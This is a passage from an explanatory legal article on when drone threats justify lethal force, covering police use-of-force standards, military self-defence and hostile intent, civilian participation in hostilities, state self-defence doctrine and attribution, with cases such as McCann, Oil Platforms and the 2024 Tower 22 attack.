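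Opponents of interception over Ukraine could cite this as a defensive role that quickly grew to include attacks on launch sites. The comparison is imperfect because Iran was directly attacking several of Britain's partners, who wanted help. But the case shows that a government may find it difficult to keep shooting at drones without also attacking their launchers, especially once its own people are under fire.

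## When does a drone threat justify killing people?

In a country at peace, police may kill a drone's operator only if nothing less will save someone's life. That is rare, partly because shooting the operator often doesn't stop the drone. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy operators at any time, but may kill civilians who fly attack drones only while those civilians are taking part in the fighting. A government may attack another state's launch crews only in self-defence. Lawyers disagree about how serious the drone attacks must be to justify self-defence and how sure the government must be of who sent the drones.

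### A police officer facing an operator

Courts use the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) to interpret the right to life, although the principles are not a treaty. Officers must try non-violent means first. They may shoot to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a crime that gravely threatens life, to arrest a person who presents such a danger, or to prevent his escape. Even then, they may shoot to kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The same limits apply to soldiers who exercise police powers, as guards at a base may do, and they still apply during a public emergency.

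Killing a drone operator can protect life only if he still controls the danger, which depends on what the drone is doing.

| Situation | Would stopping the operator remove the danger? |
|---|---|
| He is steering an explosive drone towards people | perhaps, but the drone will come down somewhere with its explosive |
| The drone is hovering, and he has to release its bomb | probably, at least for the moment |
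| The drone is flying to stored coordinates or a target he has already marked | no |
| The drone has crashed | no, unless he has another drone or can set off the explosive from a distance |

If the drone will keep flying without its operator, officers would do better to spend the remaining seconds warning the people in its path or trying to bring it down. A crashed drone can still kill, and shooting its operator does not make it safe. *They tried to move it to safety* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a fallen explosive drone killed two Israeli reservists as they moved it away from other troops, even though its remote control was off.

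Sometimes a drone attack goes unnoticed for hours, which gives the operator time to leave. On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying the explosive Semtex hit the wing of a Ukrainian cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport in Germany and fell off without exploding. According to Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Explosive drone at Leipzig airport*, an airport bus driver found it four hours later. DW's *Germany* (2026) reports that federal police used a robot to defuse the bomb. That left a criminal investigation, which the federal prosecutor took over two days later, according to Hansen and More of Reuters.

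Officers may also be wrong about the operator. In August 2026 a drone set off a security alert at Israel's Ben-Gurion Airport, and airport police looked for its operator. The Jerusalem Post's *Civilian drone triggers alert at Ben-Gurion Airport* reports that the drone belonged to a civilian videographer.

### What the Gibraltar shootings show

The leading European judgment on such mistakes concerns a suspected car bomb. In March 1988 British special forces shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. According to Quimbee's *McCann v. United Kingdom*, the soldiers' superiors had told them that the suspects could set off a large bomb by radio at the push of a button. The soldiers fired when the suspects made sudden movements. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator. The car they had parked contained no bomb, and the IRA had left the explosives in Spain.

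In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights held that force must be no more than "absolutely necessary". The court accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, with good reason, that they had to fire, so the shooting itself did not breach the right to life. But it faulted the planning of the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar instead of arresting them at the border, and had made too little allowance for errors in the intelligence they gave to soldiers trained to shoot to kill (Tan, 1995, *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life*). The court found against Britain by only ten votes to nine, and the dissenting judges thought the majority had relied on hindsight.

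A drone controller is much like the imagined button, because a guard cannot tell what a movement of the operator's thumb will do. Under the McCann judgment, a guard who shoots an operator because he reasonably but mistakenly believes the man is about to drop a bomb may have done nothing wrong. The state could still be responsible if the guard's commanders had told him, without good evidence, that every drone near the fence was armed. It could also be responsible if police knew of a planned attack and waited for the launch when they could have made an arrest.

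### How little a drone reveals to a military unit

Unit self-defence is the military term for a commander's right to protect a unit without waiting for a political decision. Opinio Juris' *Guest Post* (2014), citing a handbook on rules of engagement, says this right, which some armed forces also treat as a duty, covers both hostile acts and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack already under way, while hostile intent is a threat of imminent force that the commander has to infer from behaviour.

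Some behaviour is easy to interpret. Lawfare gives the example of an American aircraft that detects the kind of radar used to aim anti-aircraft missiles. Under US standing rules, the crew may destroy the radar before anyone fires, because there are few innocent reasons for pointing it at an aircraft.

A small drone gives no comparable signal. It can fly straight at a base to film it, to bomb it, or because its operator has lost control. Soldiers may learn little even from identifying the model. The Gerbera drones that Russia probably sent into Poland in September 2025 can be decoys or carry explosives, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. The European Policy Centre's *Shooting Down an Enemy Aircraft is Far from Simple Under International Law* notes that Poland could not know before impact whether they were armed.

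Commanders can look for other evidence, such as an earlier attack or a drone's response to warnings. In October 2023 an American jet shot down a Turkish drone that had come within half a kilometre of US troops in Syria. Turkish drones had bombed targets about a kilometre from the troops that morning. The Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* argues that an armed drone entering a warning zone may show hostile intent if its operators know about the zone and have ignored repeated warnings. The zone alone does not give anyone permission to fire, and the argument is weaker if the operators never received the warnings.

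Before firing at a person near a drone, a unit has to connect him to the drone and show that he is still part of the threat. Evidence about the drone alone is not enough, because a man on a nearby hill may be its pilot or a shepherd watching it.

Mistakes about hostile intent have killed many people. In August 2021, three days after a bomber killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport, the United States fired a missile at a car that its drone crews had followed for hours. The military described the strike as self-defence against an imminent attack. The missile killed an aid worker and nine members of his family, seven of them children, and the suspected explosives were probably water containers. Gaston (2017) quotes an investigator who called American troops' use of self-defence and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2011 and 2012.

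A very narrow rule also gets soldiers killed. Most European armies base self-defence on their national criminal law, which gives soldiers less freedom to act on ambiguous signs. A British soldier told Gaston that this meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". The risk is easier to accept when a unit can shoot down the drone, because the unit then doesn't have to guess whether a person is a threat.

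Unit self-defence is also a poor justification for large operations planned days in advance. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (Gaston, 2019) describes how the United States has stretched it since 2001 to cover strikes far from any battlefield. Unit self-defence lets commanders act without consulting their government when they have only seconds to respond. If they have a week, the decision belongs to the government, under the stricter rules for force between states.

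### Operators and their helpers in wartime

In an armed conflict, an enemy soldier who flies drones is a lawful target even when he is asleep or eating. In June 2026, the Ukrainian magazine Focus reported that Ukrainian forces had killed a Russian drone operator involved in attacks on civilians in Kherson. Those attacks may have been why they hunted him, but he was a lawful target because he was an enemy soldier. If he had surrendered, Ukraine could lawfully have tried him for war crimes but not killed him.

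Civilians are harder cases because they lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, as Tribunal for Putin's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* notes. The ICRC's 2009 guidance counts an act as direct participation if it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or protected people and objects, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. Volodymyr Hryshko of the Ukrainian human-rights group Truth Hounds gives similar tests in UNITED24 Media. The table applies these tests to drone warfare.

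| What the civilian does | May the enemy attack him? |
|---|---|
| Flies an explosive drone at soldiers | yes, while he prepares, flies and leaves |
| Flies a camera drone to direct artillery | yes, for the same period |
| Delivers drones to a crew about to launch them | probably |
| Reports enemy vehicles through a phone app | disputed |
| Assembles drones in a distant workshop | disputed, but the workshop is a lawful target |
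| Gives money for drones | no |
| Shoots at a drone that is unlawfully attacking him | no |

Ukrainians can use a government chatbot called eVorog to send photographs and locations of Russian forces. Officials check the reports and pass them to Delta, the army's digital map, according to Small Wars Journal, so a message may lead to a drone strike. If a villager reports a column so that a waiting crew can attack it, most lawyers would probably call that direct participation in hostilities. If she sends a photograph that officials check and combine with other information hours later, the link is weaker. Russian soldiers may be unable to tell which of these she is doing, or whether she is just calling her sister, and if in doubt they must treat her as a civilian.

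Lawyers disagree about whether an enemy may target people who build drones in a workshop. The ICRC requires a person's act to cause the harm in a single step, and somebody still has to launch a finished drone. Some military lawyers think this test gives too much protection to people who build weapons for a particular attack. Under either view, an enemy may bomb the workshop if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, so the attack can lawfully kill a worker whom the enemy may not target at home.

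Another disagreement is over when a part-time fighter may be attacked. Suppose a volunteer flies attack drones every night and runs a shop by day. In the ICRC's view, he regains a civilian's protection from attack each morning, unless he has in effect become a fighting member of an armed group. The Pentagon's law of war manual rejects this "revolving door" of protection and would allow an attack on him between flights if he keeps taking part. The Pentagon's position protects soldiers better against part-time pilots, but it puts the shop's customers at greater risk and requires reliable evidence of what he does at night.

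A volunteer also faces a legal risk if the enemy captures him. A captured soldier is a prisoner of war, and the enemy may not punish him merely for fighting, but Truth Hounds warns that a state can prosecute a civilian just for taking part in the fighting.

### When may a state answer with force?

A government that wants to attack another state's launch crews needs more than proof that a drone crossed its border. The right of self-defence depends on an "armed attack". The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, interpreted that phrase in 1986 in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States. The United States had armed rebels in Nicaragua and mined its ports. It claimed to be defending El Salvador, whose rebels had received weapons from Nicaragua.

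The court held that only the "most grave forms" of force are armed attacks, which excludes a mere border incident or supplying rebels with weapons. It also found that the American response was unnecessary, because El Salvador had beaten back the rebels' main offensive months before the United States acted, and disproportionate, because mining ports went far beyond what the aid to the rebels could justify.

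The Oil Platforms judgment of 2003 is closer to the problem of drones. In 1987 a missile hit an American-flagged tanker near Kuwait, and in 1988 a mine badly damaged a US warship in the Gulf without killing anyone. After each incident the United States blamed Iran and destroyed Iranian oil platforms. The judges did not rule out that mining a single warship could be an armed attack, but they found that the United States had not proved Iran's responsibility for either incident. Mines from the same area as the 1988 incident had serial numbers matching Iranian ones, which the judges called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

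The court also found that attacking the platforms had not been necessary. The United States said Iran used them for military purposes, but there was no sign that US officials had complained to Iran about this. The 1988 response, part of a larger operation that also destroyed Iranian warships, was disproportionate to the damage to one ship, which had not sunk. By the same reasoning, a government that responds to a drone by bombing an unrelated naval base has a weak claim of self-defence, even if it knows who sent the drone.

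The United States rejects the court's threshold and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack, although the response must still be necessary and proportionate. Under this rule, a drone that blew up an empty shed would trigger the right of self-defence. Attackers therefore can't use even low-level force without risking a forcible reply, but a border incident can also more easily become a war. Other rulings conflict with the American view. In 2005 a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia said that small border clashes between infantry units are not armed attacks, even if people die.

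Most states accept that a government may use force before an attack begins if the attack is imminent, but they disagree about what "imminent" means. On a strict view, an attack is imminent only when there is no time left for anything but force. Anderson and Gluck (2024), in *Law and the Biden Administration's Response to the Attack in Jordan*, describe the American approach as a flexible assessment of many factors. A crew loading drones after its government has ordered an attack would probably pose an imminent threat under either test, but a warehouse full of drones would not without evidence that someone was about to use them.

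The kind of force a state plans to use determines whether it must first decide if a drone incursion was an armed attack. European Pravda's *What is the goal of Russia's mass drone attack on Poland* (2025) and Völkerrechtsblog both conclude that the incursion into Poland was not an armed attack, while the European Policy Centre argues that Poland acted in self-defence when it destroyed the drones. Poland did not need to settle this question to clear its own airspace, because a state can enforce its border without claiming self-defence, but it would have needed to settle it before striking a launch site in Russia.

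### Can small attacks add up?

An attacker can send many drones that each do too little damage to count as an armed attack. Under the accumulation theory, the victim may add the incidents together when judging whether an armed attack has occurred. The International Court of Justice has discussed the idea without clearly adopting it. In the Oil Platforms case, it said the incidents did not amount to an armed attack on the United States "even taken cumulatively", which suggests that a different series of incidents might.

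Treating a series of drone incidents as one attack is reasonable when the same attacker is carrying out a plan. Otherwise a state could send one drone a week indefinitely, and its neighbour could never strike the crew. But the total means little if different groups sent the drones, or if some had gone astray. A government could also collect old incidents until it had enough to excuse a war it already wanted. Lawyers have not agreed how close together the incidents must be or how much damage they must do in total.

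Whether a drone incursion counts as a use of force can depend on intent. On 7 May 2026 a Ukrainian drone exploded at an oil storage site in Latvia, probably because Russian electronic warfare had diverted it. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* finds that Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty whether or not it meant to. But the UN Charter prohibits force "against" another state, which the article reads as requiring some purpose. If Russia was only defending itself from Ukrainian drones, it may not have used force against Latvia. That changes if Russia knew its electronic warfare was likely to send armed drones over the border and did nothing to prevent it. Even then, the article concludes, the damage was too slight to count as an armed attack under the court's test, so Latvia would have no right of self-defence against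 Russia. Latvia could still use force to keep drones out of its territory, and it could take peaceful measures such as suspending obligations it owes Russia.

### Proving who sent the drone

Wreckage usually shows who built a drone but is less likely to show who launched it. A government that wants to retaliate also has to know who gave the order. After a drone hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, in May 2026, President Putin suggested that it might have been Ukrainian, according to JURIST's *Romania dispatch* (2026). The suggestion suited him, but Ukrainian drones had strayed into the Baltic states.

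The Leipzig investigation began with the drone and whose DNA was on it. *Federal Government* (2026) reports that the German government blamed Russia four weeks later. DNA might identify the person who handled a bomb, but to hold Russia responsible, Germany would also have to show that this person worked for the Russian state or acted on its instructions. Even then, many lawyers would doubt that the incident was an armed attack, because the bomb did not explode and nobody was hurt.

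Under the Nicaragua judgment, a drone attack by an armed group counts as a state's armed attack only if the state sent the group or was substantially involved in the attack. Supplying the weapon is not enough. This protects states from being attacked for every weapon they have sold, but it also benefits a state that arms and encourages a group without leaving written orders. A court is unlikely to rule before a government decides whether to retaliate, so in practice the government judges its own evidence and may keep most of it secret.

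### The attack on Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22 in Jordan, near the Syrian and Iraqi borders. It hit the living quarters while most of the troops slept. The Islamic Resistance in Iraq, an alliance of Iranian-backed militias, claimed responsibility. An Army investigation obtained by The Washington Post (2025) found that the attack wounded more than 70 people and was most likely preventable.

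About 90 minutes before the explosion, the base received a report that militias were using social media to discuss an attack. Four minutes before the explosion, an unknown object appeared on the radar, but the watch team was following an American drone that was coming in to land. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or told the 350 troops to take cover. Soldiers said afterwards that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

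Senior commanders had also left the base poorly protected. Four months earlier, they had refused its request for a system that could shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. They had refused a better radar too. A state does not lose its right of self-defence because its defences were bad, but an order to take cover might have saved lives without the use of force.

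The American strikes of 2 February hit sites in Iraq and Syria used by the militias and by the Quds Force, the branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that works with armed groups abroad. In the White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House and President Pro Tempore* (2024), President Biden cited self-defence under Article 51 and said the strikes were meant to deter further attacks and to "degrade and disrupt" the ongoing series.

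Under American law, he relied on his constitutional powers and on two old authorisations from Congress, one passed after the attacks of September 2001 and the other before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Anderson and Gluck explain the argument that if Congress has authorised a campaign against the Islamic State, it has also authorised the defence of troops taking part in it, even against other attackers. This argument was harder to apply to Tower 22 because the base's main link to that campaign was supplying another base, al-Tanf in Syria, and experts doubted that al-Tanf's purpose was still to fight the Islamic State.

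At the UN Security Council on 5 February, Britain supported the United States' right to self-defence. Iraq and Syria said the strikes had violated their sovereignty and reported civilian casualties, according to UN News' *Middle East* (2024). Syria accused the United States of distorting Article 51. Russia called the strikes unlawful, and China said they would feed a cycle of retaliation. Iran denied responsibility for the militias' attacks.

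Michael Schmitt makes the best legal defence of the strikes in *Attacking the Quds Force and Affiliated Groups under the Jus ad Bellum* (Lieber Institute, 2024). He notes that American officials often talked about retaliation, which is never a legal ground for force. But the militias had been attacking US troops for months. If they were coordinating, the United States was responding to a continuing campaign and could lawfully attack their weapons and command posts to stop the next attack. Schmitt thinks the Jordan attack, which killed three people and wounded dozens, was plainly grave enough by itself to justify force.

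Critics had already challenged this reasoning after a smaller American strike in Syria in February 2021. Just Security argued that using force in response to an attack that has clearly ended is an unlawful reprisal, even if it is proportionate. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, told Notre Dame News that a state may use force on another state's territory only if that state is responsible for the attack. But the United States and many of its allies accept force against an armed group in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop the group. Iraq's government had objected to the militias' attacks but had not managed to end them.

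The charge of reprisal is weaker here than it would be after a single attack, because the militias had attacked so often. The best support for the charge is that a leading militia, Kata'ib Hezbollah, had already promised to suspend its attacks. The United States had reason to doubt that promise but little time to test it. The militias reportedly claimed four more attacks on 3 February.

The case for bombing the Quds Force was harder to make in public. Schmitt says it depends on whether Iran was substantially involved in the militias' attacks, which he could not establish from open sources. The Justice Department has since said that wreckage from Tower 22 came from an Iranian Shahed, with a navigation system made by a company that sold almost all its navigation systems to the Revolutionary Guards. This is strong evidence that Iran supplied the drone, but it does not show that Iran ordered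 or helped plan the attack. In 2026 a jury convicted an engineer of illegally exporting technology to that company, but none of the charges concerned Tower 22, and the judge kept evidence about the attack out of the trial, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

### Four cases

In peacetime, guards may not shoot someone for filming a base with a drone. The Pentagon's new rules on such drones do not change this, because the Department of War's *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* describes them only as a policy for countering the drones. Police should find the operator and question or arrest him.

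Lawyers would disagree more about a base abroad where militias have attacked before. Soldiers at Tower 22 saw small reconnaissance drones nearby in the months before the fatal attack. A drone operator filming the barracks may be choosing a target, but an attack that might come weeks later is not imminent under most interpretations of the term. If the live video is helping to aim mortar fire, the operator is already taking part in an attack. In an armed conflict, soldiers may kill an enemy scout even when no attack is imminent.

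Suppose a drone carrying a visible explosive is 600 metres from a crowd and flying towards it at 20 metres a second. A police officer has 30 seconds to act and can see the pilot, but cannot reach him or safely hit the drone. The officer may shoot the pilot if the pilot is still steering and the drone would probably crash in an empty car park once he was shot. The UN principles allow the officer to skip the warning if giving one would put lives at risk.

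The answer changes if the drone would carry on to the crowd without its pilot, because killing him would then save nobody. The officer will rarely know how the drone behaves when it loses its link. Some lawyers would accept a reasonable belief that shooting the pilot might help, since dozens of people could otherwise die. Others would say that "strictly unavoidable" requires good grounds to think shooting him will work. The McCann judgment supports the officer if he had good reasons for his belief, but a court applying it would also ask why he had no better way of stopping the drone.

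If an attacker's drone crashes without exploding and he runs away empty-handed, police should chase him under the UN principles, because they don't need to kill him to protect anyone. If he is running towards a van where a second drone is ready to launch, the danger is still imminent and they may be justified in shooting him.

The law on cases between these two situations varies by country. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) allows US police to use deadly force against a fleeing suspect if they have good reason to think he has committed a crime involving serious violence, and force is necessary to prevent his escape. An American court might therefore excuse a shot that breached the international standard. The European court has ruled out lethal force against fugitives who pose no danger and are not suspected of violence, but that ruling doesn't cover a failed bomber, because he is suspected of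 violence. In wartime, an enemy soldier who runs away remains a lawful target unless he surrenders. A civilian pilot can also be attacked as he leaves the launch position, but in the ICRC's view he can't be attacked once he is back home.

Suppose seven explosive drones cross the same border in two months. Five blow up in fields, one damages a fuel depot, and the last kills two people in their flat. Radar tracks and intercepted orders show that one military unit in the neighbouring country launched all seven deliberately.

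On the American view, the first explosion in a field was already an armed attack. A lawyer who follows the Nicaragua judgment would probably not find an armed attack until at least the deaths, and might still call them a border incident. Someone who accepts the accumulation theory would count all seven drones as one campaign, which makes the case for self-defence much stronger. Without the intercepted orders, that case would be much weaker, because jamming or a faulty navigation system could explain the same tracks.

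Even with a right of self-defence, the victim has to show that force is needed to stop an eighth drone. If the neighbour has withdrawn the unit and offered compensation, a strike looks like revenge. If the unit is preparing another launch and protests have failed, attacking its crew and vehicles is the easiest response to defend. Bombing the factory that made the drones would be harder to justify, particularly if the unit already had enough drones to last for months. The law of war would also apply to the strike, so the victim could kill the launch crew but would have to wait or choose another weapon if a school bus was passing.
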